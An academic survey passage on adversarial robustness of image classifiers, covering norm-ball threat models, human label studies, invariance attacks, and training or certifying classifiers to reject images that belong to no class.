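The judges have the same opinion of the picture in all three rows. Under forced choice, the six undecided judges help the classifier, because "more like a bicycle" and "a bicycle" count as the same vote. The result also depends on which alternative is offered. If the options were "bicycle" and "eyeglasses", and four of those six found the rings more like glasses, the vote would be five to five.

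For None images, the middle row is clearly the most informative, because it lets people answer that an image belongs to no class. It still needs a way to separate "none" from "cannot tell". The single "N/A" button in Song and colleagues' study was enough to discard bad digits but would not be enough to build a set of None images.

The number of judges also matters. If a fixed share of people would call a picture a bird, and the judges are a random sample who answer independently, the chance of accepting the picture as a bird is as follows.

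| Share of people who would say "bird" | Majority of five | All of three | All of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.9% | 85.7% | 59.9% |
| 60% | 68.3% | 21.6% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 16.3% | 2.7% | Almost zero |

A majority vote of five judges rarely rejects a clear picture, but it accepts most pictures that only 60 percent of people would call a bird. Requiring a unanimous vote of ten rejects almost all of those, but also two in five of the clear ones. Requiring a unanimous vote of three gives rejection rates in between for both kinds of picture.

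The contest lets attackers resubmit a similar picture after a rejection, and a team could send in ten versions of the 60 percent picture in a day. The probability that at least one would pass three independent judges is $1 - (1 - 0.216)^{10}$, or about 91 percent. In practice the chance would be lower, because similar pictures tend to get similar answers and judges must be confident that nobody will disagree with them. The defender could still appeal, and the review board could then ask more judges, which moves the decision towards the right-hand column of the table.

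## What the norm-ball threat model assumes and leaves out

Asking judges about every image is slow and expensive, and a norm ball makes it unnecessary, because every image within distance $\varepsilon$ of a labeled photograph inherits its label. For a classifier $f$, robust accuracy is then

$$\mathrm{RA}_\varepsilon(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\, f(x+\delta) = y \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon \,\big]$$

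where $(x, y)$ is a random test image with its label.

This number measures mistakes that matter only if four premises are true:

- The starting image has a label.
- Every image in the ball keeps that label.
- Distance in the chosen norm tracks how much the meaning of an image changes.
- Attackers begin with such an image and stay close to it.

### Images with no label to copy

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) represents human judgement by a function $O$, which maps each image to its class, or to a "garbage class" $\bot$ if people could not label it. For a None image, $O(x) = \bot$. The $y$ in robust accuracy is never $\bot$, because the test sets contain only images of listed classes. Static could affect the score only if it lay inside the ball around a labeled photograph, and a ball of radius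 8/255 is too small to contain it.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, describe the ball as a "label propagation mechanism" that reaches only a small fraction of all possible images, and say the rest are difficult to evaluate automatically. That difficulty is a good reason to leave None images out of an automated test, but robust accuracy still doesn't measure errors in general.

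### A grey image in every ball

The assumption that labels stay the same throughout the ball must fail at a large enough radius. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, a uniform grey image with every value at 0.5 differs from any other image by at most 0.5 per value, so it lies in the L-infinity ball of radius 0.5 around every image. A classifier that was robust at this radius on photographs of both a bird and a bicycle would have to label the same grey image both "bird" and "bicycle".

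If the radius is large enough that every test image can be perturbed into plain grey, a classifier can be robust only on test images of one class, because it gives only one answer for plain grey. CIFAR-10 has equally many test images in each of its ten classes, so no classifier can have a robust accuracy above 10 percent at this radius. A classifier that sensibly abstains on plain grey would have a robust accuracy of zero.

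The same conflict can occur at smaller radii. If two images with different labels are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, the image halfway between them lies in both balls, so any label the classifier gives it is wrong for at least one of them.

| Radius | A black pixel can become | A white pixel can become | Two images conflict if no value differs by more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 (always true) |
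| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 8/255 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.06 |

At a radius of 8/255, the norm balls around two photographs overlap only if the photographs are almost identical. Researchers use radii of 0.3 and 0.4 only for MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all close to black or white. Images of two different digits almost always differ by more than 0.8 in at least one pixel, so a classifier can be robust around both.

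The copied labels can be wrong even when no test images conflict. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) considers a classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white. If a digit is purely black and white, changing each pixel by less than 0.5 doesn't affect the rounded image or the classifier's answer. But a change of 0.49 can fade a white digit on black to 0.51 on 0.49, a difference of about five brightness levels out of 255. Most people would see plain grey, while the classifier would still identify the digit with its original confidence.

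### Changes that people notice and classifiers ignore

Ordinary adversarial examples exploit a classifier that is too sensitive, because its answer changes when the meaning of the image has not. Invariance-based adversarial examples exploit the opposite fault. Tramèr and colleagues define one as an image $x^*$ in the ball around a correctly classified image $x$ such that

$$f(x^*) = f(x), \qquad O(x^*) \ne O(x), \qquad O(x^*) \ne \bot$$

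People now see a different class, but the classifier gives its old answer. The last condition excludes images that have stopped showing any class. (The altered photographs in Borji's work, which keep their labels after turning into noise, are of that excluded kind.)

A constant classifier is the extreme case. No attack can change its output, and it misclassifies every image outside one class. Jacobsen and colleagues also give a less obvious example, in which a classifier must distinguish points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. Their classifier measures a point's distance from the origin but ignores ten of the coordinates, which hardly affects its accuracy on random points.

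An attacker can start with a point on the inner sphere and increase the ten ignored coordinates until it reaches the outer sphere, and the classifier will still assign it to the inner one. The attacker can also start with a point on the outer sphere, shrink the other 490 coordinates, and enlarge the ten to compensate. The point stays on the outer sphere, but the classifier now assigns it to the inner one. Both errors occur because the classifier ignores ten coordinates, but a test that looks only for changes in the classifier's answer would miss the first.

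To find such images on MNIST, Jacobsen and colleagues searched the training set for the image of another digit most similar to a given test digit, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size. They then moved each pixel of the test digit towards that image, by at most 0.3. A second attack limited the number of changed pixels (the L0 norm) instead of the size of each change, and changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. Tramèr and colleagues added images made with a per-pixel limit of 0.4 and some digits that one of them altered by hand in an image editor.

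Forty people then labeled the results, mixed with unaltered digits. An attack succeeded if at least 70 percent of them agreed on a new label.

| Limit on the change | Label changed, automated attack | Label changed, altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pixels | 55% | not reported |
| 0.3 per pixel | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 per pixel | 37% | 88% |

The 55 and 21 percent may be slightly too high. The text of the 2019 paper reports that 48 and 14 digits out of 100 changed under the 70 percent rule. For the attack on few pixels, 48 also fits the other counts, since 34 digits kept their label and 18 had no agreed label, for a total of 100. Even with the lower figures, the assumption that the label stays constant fails at 0.3, a standard radius for MNIST.

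Tramèr and colleagues ran several classifiers on the digits whose label had changed, and counted how often each gave the new label.

| Classifier | Few pixels changed | 0.3 per pixel | 0.4 per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained at 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS, which rounds pixels to black or white | 47% | 0% | 8% |

The undefended network agreed with people most often, so the defences seem to have made this kind of error more common. The column for 0.3 is weak evidence by itself, because 33 percent of 21 digits is only seven. In the 2019 paper, a different undefended network got none of those digits right either. Tramèr and colleagues ran a better test by training a series of networks at radii from 0 to 0.4. The larger the training radius, the less often the network agreed with people on the altered digits, and even networks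 trained at radii below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one.

### A correct proof about the wrong labels

Zhang and colleagues had proved that their certified classifier labels 87 percent of MNIST test images correctly and that no change of up to 0.4 per pixel alters those labels. On the 100 digits from the automated attack at that radius, the classifier gave the original label 96 percent of the time, as expected from the proof, but it matched the labels people gave the altered digits only 63 percent of the time. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it matched people's labels 12 percent of the time, about as often as random guessing would.

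A classifier that never changed its answer would get nearly these figures, because people's labels stayed the same for 63 percent of the automated examples and 12 percent of the handmade ones.

Tramèr and colleagues call this a break of the defence, while acknowledging that the proof is correct. Both descriptions are reasonable. The answer was constant, as the theorem guarantees, but the assumption that a constant answer inside this ball is correct was false.

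Such a classifier can still do well on ordinary test digits. Tramèr and colleagues explain why with a simplified task in which one number, either 1/2 or −1/2, determines the true label. A second number, either 1 or −1, usually has the same sign as the first, and cleaning up the dataset makes them agree more often, say 99 percent of the time. A classifier that uses only the second number withstands any change smaller than 1 and is right 99 percent of the time. But changing the first number by just over 1/2 reverses the true label without changing the classifier's output.

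They suggest that MNIST contains similar shortcuts. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue to whether a digit is an 8, and small changes to pixel values barely affect that number. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits made the networks agree with people more often, but the networks trained at large radii still did worse than an undefended network.

### What people see at 8/255

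MNIST radii are unusually large, so these results don't show that 8/255 is too large for colour photographs. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested that radius on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained a classifier that correctly classified 93.68 percent of unaltered test images and 73.71 percent of those attacked within 8/255, which was a record at the time. It misclassified the other 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked images.

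Three members of the research team labeled those 2,629 attacked images and rated their confidence as low or high. On average, they labeled about 64 percent correctly. They then labeled the unaltered versions. Their accuracy was 25 percent lower on the attacked images, so the small size of the pictures doesn't explain all the errors. GPT-4 labeled 44.12 percent of the attacked images correctly.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of these four labelers gave the original label, or if one of the three people gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, more than a quarter of those that had fooled the classifier. They call 39 percent of the invalid images "deceptive", because most of the people gave the same wrong label as the classifier. In the others, the object had become too unclear to name. A classifier that labels a deceptive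 image a cat may be right, since the image now looks like a cat.

| | All 10,000 images | Without the 727 invalid ones |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People, estimated | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The human figures are based on the assumption that people would correctly label all 7,371 attacked images that the classifier got right. Nobody checked this, and the three labelers knew the purpose of the study, so 90.46 percent is a rough estimate. It also doesn't measure how people would do against an attack designed to fool them. The comparison still shows that a perfect score on this benchmark would require a classifier to give the original label to images that no longer show the original object.

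In the study, invalid images account for about 7 of the 26 percentage points between the classifier and a perfect score. The remaining errors, on 1,902 images, are mostly real mistakes, so the ball of radius 8/255 is still a fairly good test for a network at this level.

The norm-ball test was probably better suited to earlier networks. Bartoldson and colleagues cite Gaziv and colleagues, who found that attacks on robust networks fool people more often than attacks on ordinary ones. A faint pattern that means nothing to people is enough to change an ordinary network's answer, but an attack on a robust network more often has to add something people can recognize. Invalid images will therefore make up a growing share of the remaining failures as networks improve, much like label drift in generated images.

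Larger radii are harder to justify on photographs because changes of that size can alter what people see. Tramèr and colleagues cite an example in which a change of 16/255 makes a cat look like a shower curtain, another ImageNet class. They also cite human studies in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, and attacks at 32/255 that could turn one CIFAR-10 class into another. Some researchers were nevertheless training classifiers to ignore changes of 32/255.

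### Distance and meaning

Choosing a radius is hard because images with different meanings can be as close together as images with the same meaning. In two examples from Tramèr and colleagues, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple in an ImageNet photograph produced an L2 distance of 19, and replacing a hermit crab with a strawberry produced 22. Random noise with the same L2 norm was barely visible. Any photograph with a small object has this problem, because covering the object changes few pixels.

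A distance measure is aligned with people's judgement if, for every image $x$, each image of the same class is closer to $x$ than any image of another class. Such a measure would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier, because with one labeled example per class, you could classify any new image correctly by choosing the class of the nearest example.

Without alignment, no radius is satisfactory. Let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that turns $x$ into an image of another class. If the radius is larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, a classifier counts as robust at $x$ only if it mislabels an image in the ball. If the radius is smaller, the ball leaves out some images that people consider the same as $x$, such as a copy shifted by a few pixels. Benchmarks also use one radius for the whole dataset, although $\varepsilon^*(x)$ differs between images. For example, a 1 needs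 less alteration than an 8 to become another digit.

A norm-ball test can be fair without alignment, as long as no image inside the ball has changed class. A small radius can ensure this for nearly every photograph, but the test covers less as the radius shrinks.

### Whether attackers start from a labeled photograph

Gilmer and colleagues doubt that the rules of the norm-ball setting match what attackers do. They group attackers by the inputs each is free to submit, and look for a real system in which each restriction would make sense.

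| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| Something indistinguishable from a given input | No convincing example found |
| Any version of a given input that preserves its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match that must get past a copyright filter |
| Anything that would not look suspicious | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past a face scanner and human guards |
| Anything that carries a required content | Spam or malware |
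| Anything at all | A face shown to a stolen phone to unlock it |

Viewers of an illegal boxing stream will put up with odd cropping or a wide border, so the attacker has no reason to keep the changes small. Spammers who send their advertisement as a picture make it from scratch, so it has no original to resemble.

Researchers often justify studying small perturbations with the example of an attacker who alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car ignores it. Gilmer and colleagues object that the attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which works in any light and needs no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow over by accident, so the car has to cope with missing signs regardless of attacks. Gilmer and colleagues raise similar objections to subtle changes to number plates and cheques, because a person reviewing the picture would notice the discrepancy.

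An attacker may not need to alter an image. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong. Defences often make this easier by lowering accuracy on unaltered images. The record classifier by Bartoldson and colleagues gets 6.32 percent of those wrong, so an attacker who submits random test images would need about 16 attempts on average, compared with about 200 against a classifier with 99.5 percent accuracy.

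They also attacked an MNIST classifier that had withstood many attacks within a norm ball of radius 0.3. They changed only the background, leaving the digit and its immediate surroundings alone. The digits remained readable, but the classifier got all of them wrong. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled it, after a median of six attempts and with no knowledge of the network.

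Ian Goodfellow, a co-author who had helped introduce the norm-ball setting, disagreed with part of this argument. He objected to judging a classifier by how many inputs it gets wrong. He thought it mattered more whether an attacker can find the errors easily, repeat them and use them against other models. His one-step attack reaches only a vanishingly small part of the input space, but nearly always finds an error in an undefended network.

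He suggests choosing a classifier by how often one expects an attacker. If a share $q$ of inputs come from attackers, the expected error is

$$(1-q)\, e_{\text{ordinary}} + q\, e_{\text{attacked}}$$

In one comparison he cites, a defended network was preferable to an undefended one only if at least 7.1 percent of inputs were attacks of the assumed kind. Weighing the two kinds of error this way is sensible, but it still requires knowing which attacks to expect, as Gilmer and colleagues argued. They also found no example for indistinguishable changes in 2018, but that does not prove that none exists.

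### What norm balls are good for

The case for norm balls doesn't depend on a realistic attacker. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy chose the setting as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solution would carry over to other problems. Jacobsen and colleagues show how the setting can mislead, but still call it a "useful benchmark task".

A norm ball has an exact definition, so two laboratories can test the same claim, and it also allows proofs. One simple method starts with the range of values each pixel can take inside the ball, calculates the range each first-layer unit can produce, and continues layer by layer to the logits. If the lowest possible logit for "bird" is above the highest possible logit for every other class, the classifier labels every image in the ball "bird". The alternative to a proof is to test a defence by running attacks, but Gilmer and colleagues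 count 18 defences that looked strong until someone ran better attacks.

A classifier must also be robust within a small ball to be right in general. If people see the same bird in two images and the classifier gives different answers, at least one answer is wrong. An attacker who may make large changes to a photograph can also make small ones, so a classifier that fails within the ball also fails against this attacker.

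Norm-ball robustness is far from sufficient. Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* that a change need not have a small norm to go unnoticed, and Gilmer and colleagues observed that the best solutions for norm balls did not seem to generalize to other kinds of attack. Norm-ball robustness is also necessary only at radii where people's labels stay the same, and finding those radii requires asking people. Norm balls therefore seem useful as a minimum test at a carefully chosen radius. But when they were used as a training target on MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues found that even small radii made networks more likely to ignore larger changes that matter.

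### A threat model for None images

A threat model for None images can't copy labels from a photograph, so it has to settle several other things. It must say who decides that an image belongs to no class, and what happens to images on which the judges disagree. It must also specify where the images come from, since an attacker who can submit any pixel values is much more dangerous than a broken camera or a passer-by with an unlisted object. Finally, it needs a confidence threshold $\theta$ and a minimum coverage. The strictest version of the requirement is

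$$\max_k\, p_k(x) < \theta \quad \text{for every } x \text{ with } O(x) = \bot$$

together with, for example, an answer on at least 80 percent of ordinary photographs.

Proving this is much harder than proving robustness in a ball, because nobody has a formula for the set of None images. A formula that covered exactly those images would be a perfect detector. Checking them one by one is impossible, since there are about $10^{7398}$ possible images of CIFAR-10's size.

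The layer-by-layer proof starts from a range of values for each pixel. None images include plain black and plain white, so the only ranges that contain them all run from 0 to 1 for every pixel. Those ranges also contain every other image, including every photograph of a bird, so a classifier that provably abstains on everything within them would never classify any image.

Under Borji's reversed ball, every image beyond a certain distance from all labeled photographs counts as a None image. A classifier that met this requirement would have to abstain on the upside-down bird, which is far from any labeled photograph, and on some photographs shifted by one pixel, because that shift can move an image a long way in either norm. More modest proofs are possible, such as one that confidence stays low in a small ball around a particular None image.

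The strict requirement is hard to prove, and current classifiers don't meet it. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) examined 18 CIFAR-10 networks, from an undefended one to some of the most robust available. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until a network gave a chosen class more than 90 percent confidence. The resulting images nearly always still looked like noise. Only the most robust networks produced some recognizable animals, and only for a few classes, such as dogs, deer and horses.

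To measure how varied these images are, Salvatore and colleagues computed the variance $\lambda_j$ along each of the main directions in which they differ, and from these the participation ratio

$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

The effective dimension of a set of CIFAR-10-sized images is 1 if the images vary along only one direction and 3,072 if they vary equally in every direction. It was about 10 for real photographs of one class. For images that a network confidently assigned to one class, it was about 3,060 with the undefended network and about 250 with the most robust networks.

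Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the confident regions of ordinary networks fill nearly all of image space, which would also explain why every photograph has an adversarial example close by. The high ratio they measured shows that confident errors are close to almost any random image, but not how much of the space those errors occupy. Each search started from different random noise and stopped as soon as confidence passed 90 percent. If the searches had only a short way to go, the final images would be about as varied as the starting noise, whatever the shape of the region.

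The lower ratio for robust networks suggests that training on norm balls also helps with None images. But part of this improvement probably comes from the fixed threshold. Robust networks typically have only 60 to 70 percent confidence on the test photographs they get right, while ordinary networks often have 95 percent or more. A threshold of 90 percent would make a robust network abstain on most photographs of birds as well as most noise. The comparison would be fairer if each network's threshold were set to give the same coverage.

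## Training a classifier to reject images that belong to no class

Instead of only setting a threshold on a finished classifier, one can include None images in its training and teach it to refuse them. The hard part is choosing the images. Photographs of birds share beaks, wings and feathers, so a few thousand of them tell a network a lot about the next one. None images share only the absence of every listed class. If $C_1, \dots, C_K$ are the sets of images that people would put in each class, then the None images, leaving aside ambiguous ones, are the complement

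$$[0,1]^d \setminus (C_1 \cup \dots \cup C_K)$$

where $d$ is the number of pixel values. This set includes verdigris, static, plain grey and pages of text, and it changes whenever someone adds a class to the list. It is also enormous. Roos (2020), in *Utilizing a Null Class to Restrict Decision Spaces*, counts more than $10^{1888}$ possible images of the size of an MNIST digit, and nearly all of them are None images.

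Roos uses three-pixel pictures to show why image size matters. A network had to tell rising ramps of brightness from falling ones. When trained only on ramps, it divided the whole cube of possible pictures between the two classes. When half the training pictures were random noise labeled "null", the two class regions shrank to tight blocks around the real ramps. A few thousand random points leave no large gaps in three dimensions, but with 784 pixels, covering every combination of just two brightness levels would take $2^{784}$ images, or about $10^{236}$. Any practical sample therefore represents only the kinds of None image that somebody thought to include.

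### An extra output, uniform confidence or a separate detector

There are three common ways to build the refusal into a classifier.

| Design | Training target for a None image | When the classifier abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Extra output | All probability on an added class $K+1$ | The added class has the highest score |
| Uniform low confidence | $1/K$ for every class | Confidence is below a threshold |
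| Separate detector | "Foreign", from a second network | The detector's score is below a threshold |

The network learns when to raise the extra output, unlike the rubbish logit described earlier, which is constant. The network can also distinguish None images from ambiguous ones. For a digit halfway between 1 and 7, it can split the probability between those two classes and keep the added class low. But the features it learns to treat as signs of "none" will come from the None images in its training set.

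With a uniform target, the network only has to avoid favouring any class when an image belongs to none. But a blurred bird and a square of static may then get the same low confidence, so the user can't tell whether an image is unclear or belongs to no class.

Training a separate detector does not change the classifier, so one can use methods that would ruin the classifier's accuracy. However, this requires running two networks.

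### Retraining on fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues tried the extra output on their own fooling images. They evolved CPPN patterns to fool a first network, put them in a new "fooling images" class, and trained a second network on the enlarged dataset. They then evolved new patterns against the second network, added them to the same class, and repeated the process with each newly trained network.

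The MNIST experiment started with 6,000 fooling images, about as many as there are examples of each digit, and added 1,000 per round. The first network's median confidence on the fooling images found against it was 99.99 percent. The fifteenth network's was still 99.15 percent, although fooling images made up about a quarter of its training set. The median dropped to 72.52 percent for the fourth network and 76.13 percent for the seventh, but each time it was back above 97 percent for the next network. The extra class gave no lasting protection against fooling images, though it did not hurt accuracy on ordinary digits, where error stayed at about 1 percent.

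On ImageNet, one round of retraining reduced the median confidence on fooling images from 88.1 to 11.7 percent, and the error on ordinary photographs stayed at 42.6 percent. This required a class of 9,000 fooling images, about seven times as many as a normal class has. Retraining did not prevent fooling when the class was of normal size.

Nguyen and colleagues suspect that CPPN patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from handwritten digits. To find out what the retrained network had learned, they gave it 70 recognizable CPPN images from PicBreeder, and it put 45 in the fooling class. Some of these may show things that ImageNet doesn't list, and rejecting those would be defensible. But the network had evidently learned the look of the generator's images, which is much easier than learning whether a listed object is present. The 11.7 percent figure also comes from a search with the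 same kind of generator, so it is weak evidence about static or gradient ascent.

Goodfellow and colleagues got a similar result with noise. They trained a maxout network until it made no errors on Gaussian noise, without losing accuracy on ordinary images. But when they applied one step of their gradient sign method to a noise sample, the altered sample fooled the network again.

The linear explanation accounts for this well. A gradient step changes all the pixels so that they push a class score the same way, which random sampling practically never does. The network was therefore trained on plenty of noise, but none in the directions that cause confident errors.

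### NULL labels and manufactured null samples

Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*, add a NULL output to a classifier so that it can reject altered images of digits and traffic signs. Training the network to reject every altered image would make it reject slightly unusual unaltered ones too, so the target probability for NULL depends on the size of the change. They run an attack on a set of validation images and record how many pixels it must change to succeed. If the attack succeeds on 40 percent of the images by changing fewer than a given number of pixels, training images with that many changed pixels get a NULL target of 0.4. On MNIST, the true class of a clean digit has a target of 0.9. With a NULL target of 0.4, the true class would get 0.54 and the other nine digits would share the remaining 0.06.

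The defence assumes the attacker cannot see the network's parameters. A "blind" attacker has only a small set of labeled images (100 training digits in the MNIST tests) and uses them to train a substitute network. The attacker then makes adversarial examples for the substitute, hoping they will also fool the real classifier. A "black-box" attacker can also submit images to the real classifier and see the labels it assigns.

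Under these assumptions, no adversarial digits transferred. On traffic signs, the transfer rate was close to zero when the attack changed few pixels and below 10 percent when it changed all of them slightly. Querying the classifier helped the attacker little, because it returned NULL for most queries. Accuracy on clean images was 99.46 percent for digits and 97.37 percent for signs, compared with 99.35 and 97.77 percent for ordinary networks. Hosseini and colleagues also tried a uniform target with a confidence threshold, which improved robustness but had a worse trade-off between accuracy and detection.

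These results concern images that still show a listed class, so they don't measure confident errors on None images. A classifier that answers NULL to a readable 7 has missed the correct answer. Hosseini and colleagues argue that refusing to classify is often safer, for example when a car can hand control back to the driver. They hypothesize that a network can learn to reject everything unlike its training data, but altered digits and signs test only a small part of that hypothesis.

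Roos trained MNIST networks on three kinds of null samples made without an attack: uniform noise, averages of two different digits, and digits cut into tiles and shuffled. Null samples made up half of each network's training data. Accuracy on ordinary digits was about 99 percent, slightly below the 99.23 percent of networks trained without null samples.

Training on noise alone gave only weak protection against altered digits, as expected given the size of the space of possible images. Networks trained on averaged and shuffled digits misclassified almost no images at any perturbation size from 0 to 1. However, the best of them also rejected nearly every image perturbed by more than 0.1, including many that people could easily read.

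Roos explains geometrically why the averaged digits worked. MNIST pixels are almost all black or white, so each digit lies near a corner of the cube of possible images. The gradient sign attack moves the digit along a face of the cube, where most averages of two digits also lie. Photographs have many intermediate values, so training on averages may not work for them. The attack was also a single step, computed on a network without null training. An attacker who computed the step on the defended network could choose a direction that avoids the null region. Roos leaves stronger attacks and photographs to later work.

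### Outlier exposure and ACET

Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in 2019, trains for uniform low confidence on a large collection of foreign images. With ordinary training images $x_i$ that have labels $y_i$, and outliers $z_j$, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_{y_i}(x_i) \;-\; \frac{\kappa}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(z_j)$$

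The first term is the usual training loss. The second is smallest when every class gets probability $1/K$, and its weight $\kappa$ is often 1. With ten classes, an outlier contributes 2.3 if the output is uniform and 6.1 if one class gets 99 percent and the others share the rest equally.

Researchers usually take the outliers from a huge set of miscellaneous photographs. Hein and colleagues used noise instead, because nobody knows in advance which images from outside the classes a classifier will receive. Half their outliers were uniform noise and half were training images with their pixels shuffled. They blurred all of them to add some larger structure. Their basic method, CEDA, penalizes the logarithm of the classifier's confidence on these images.

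They expected that CEDA would leave gaps between the noise samples, much as Goodfellow and colleagues had found. Their second method, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), therefore penalizes the worst case near each noise image $z$:

$$\max_{\|u - z\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \max_k \log p_k(u)$$

For each noise image, the program takes 40 gradient steps to find the image $u$ within a ball of radius 0.3 on which the network is most confident, then adjusts the network to lower its confidence on $u$. This is adversarial training in which every image in the ball is labeled "none". A radius of 0.3 would be far too large around a photograph, but it is fairly safe around noise because the ball almost never contains an image of a listed class.

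The table gives FPR@95, the share of foreign images accepted at 95 percent coverage, for networks trained on CIFAR-10. For the last row, Hein and colleagues changed noise images over 200 steps, within the same radius, to maximize the network's confidence.

| Foreign images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 81.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 78.3% | 14.6% | 11.8% |
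| CIFAR-100 | 71.5% | 72.0% | 71.1% |
| Classrooms | 66.7% | 68.0% | 67.7% |
| Attacked noise | 100.0% | 98.3% | 0.8% |

CEDA and ACET both solved the problem for the noise used in training and helped greatly with images of house numbers, but they made practically no difference for CIFAR-100, which contains objects and animals from other classes. Only ACET withstood the attack on noise. Neither method increased the test error, which was 8.87 percent for both ordinary training and CEDA, and 8.44 percent for ACET.

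The ReLU theorem still applies to ACET, which keeps the same kind of network. Scaling up noise images still produced 99.9 percent confidence on CIFAR-10, but the median scaling factor needed rose from 8.1 to 45.3. After clipping to valid pixel values, 3.4 percent of these images kept a confidence above 95 percent, down from 99.9 percent. On the network trained on house numbers, the share was still 50.2 percent.

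### Attacks on the detector

An attacker who knows how a system rejects images can search for an image that it will accept. If the system uses a confidence threshold, the attacker starts with an image that belongs to no class and changes it to raise the confidence. If the classifier has an extra output for "none", the attacker changes the image to lower that score and raise the score for another class. If the system has a separate detector, the attacker needs an image that fools both the detector and the classifier.

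Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, tested outlier exposure in this way. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with 50 million small photographs as outliers, after removing the CIFAR-100 images. Outlier exposure raised the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-100 images from 84.3 to 92.4 percent, so photographs were more useful outliers here than noise had been. But when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.01, or about two and a half brightness levels out of 255, the AUROC fell to 11.0 percent. An ordinary network scored 13.0 percent under the same attack. In one example, a network trained with outlier exposure assigns low confidence to a photograph of a chimpanzee, but high confidence after a barely visible change to the photograph.

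Bitterwolf and colleagues also trained ACET on the photographs, and it held up much better, with an AUROC of 74.5 percent under attack. This figure could be too high, because a stronger attack might have lowered it. Attacks on None images are especially likely to be weak, because all the units in a layer may output zero, which makes the gradient zero and leaves the search with no direction to follow. They therefore used 500 steps and five random restarts, and also tried images that had fooled other networks. Without those transferred images, they would have greatly overestimated the robustness of some methods. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) report that better adapted attacks broke two published defences.

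Plain confidence thresholds were no safer in later tests, including the SPOOF attack of 2025 and the 2026 searches by Salvatore and colleagues on robust networks. The much better detection figures from the same two years, such as those on NINCO, are for photographs that nobody had optimized against the detector, so they do not measure how those detectors would perform under attack.

### Certified low confidence

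A proof avoids the question of whether an attack was strong enough. Bitterwolf and colleagues call their method GOOD, for guaranteed out-of-distribution detection. It uses the layer-by-layer calculation of ranges described in the previous section, but starts from a None image $x$. The calculation gives an upper limit $U_{kl}$ on how far the logit of class $k$ can exceed that of class $l$ anywhere in the ball. Confidence in the ball is then at most

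$$\max_k \; \frac{1}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{-U_{kl}}}$$

Suppose there are ten classes and no logit can exceed another by more than 0.5. Confidence is then at most $1/(1 + 9e^{-0.5})$, or about 15.5 percent. During training, GOOD lowers these limits on the outliers. For the chimpanzee, one GOOD network's confidence is guaranteed to stay below 22.7 percent throughout the ball of radius 0.01.

The table compares methods on CIFAR-10 at the same radius, with CIFAR-100 as the foreign images. The guaranteed AUROC assumes every foreign image reaches its upper limit.

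| Training | Accuracy | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, attacked | AUROC, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.1% | 84.3% | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| Outlier exposure | 90.7% | 92.4% | 11.0% | 0.0% |
| ACET | 89.3% | 90.7% | 74.5% | 0.0% |
| GOOD, 80% setting | 90.1% | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |

The true worst case lies between the last two columns. For GOOD, these are only six points apart. For ACET, the true worst case could be anywhere up to 74.5 percent, because the calculation gives uselessly wide ranges for a network that wasn't trained with it. ACET may well be more robust than GOOD, but nobody can rule out a better attack on it.

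The 80 percent setting applies the worst-case loss only to the 80 percent of outliers with the lowest limits. This is needed because the photograph collection still contained pictures of CIFAR-10 classes, the same contamination that affects test sets. Applying the loss to every outlier raised GOOD's guaranteed AUROC to 54.2 percent but lowered its AUROC on unaltered images to 70.0 percent, because the network could only keep its confidence low around every outlier by losing confidence on ordinary photographs too. House numbers are easier to separate from other pictures. A GOOD network trained on them classified 96.3 percent of house numbers correctly and had a guaranteed AUROC of at least 97.3 percent on all four foreign sets in the main comparison, at a radius of 0.03.

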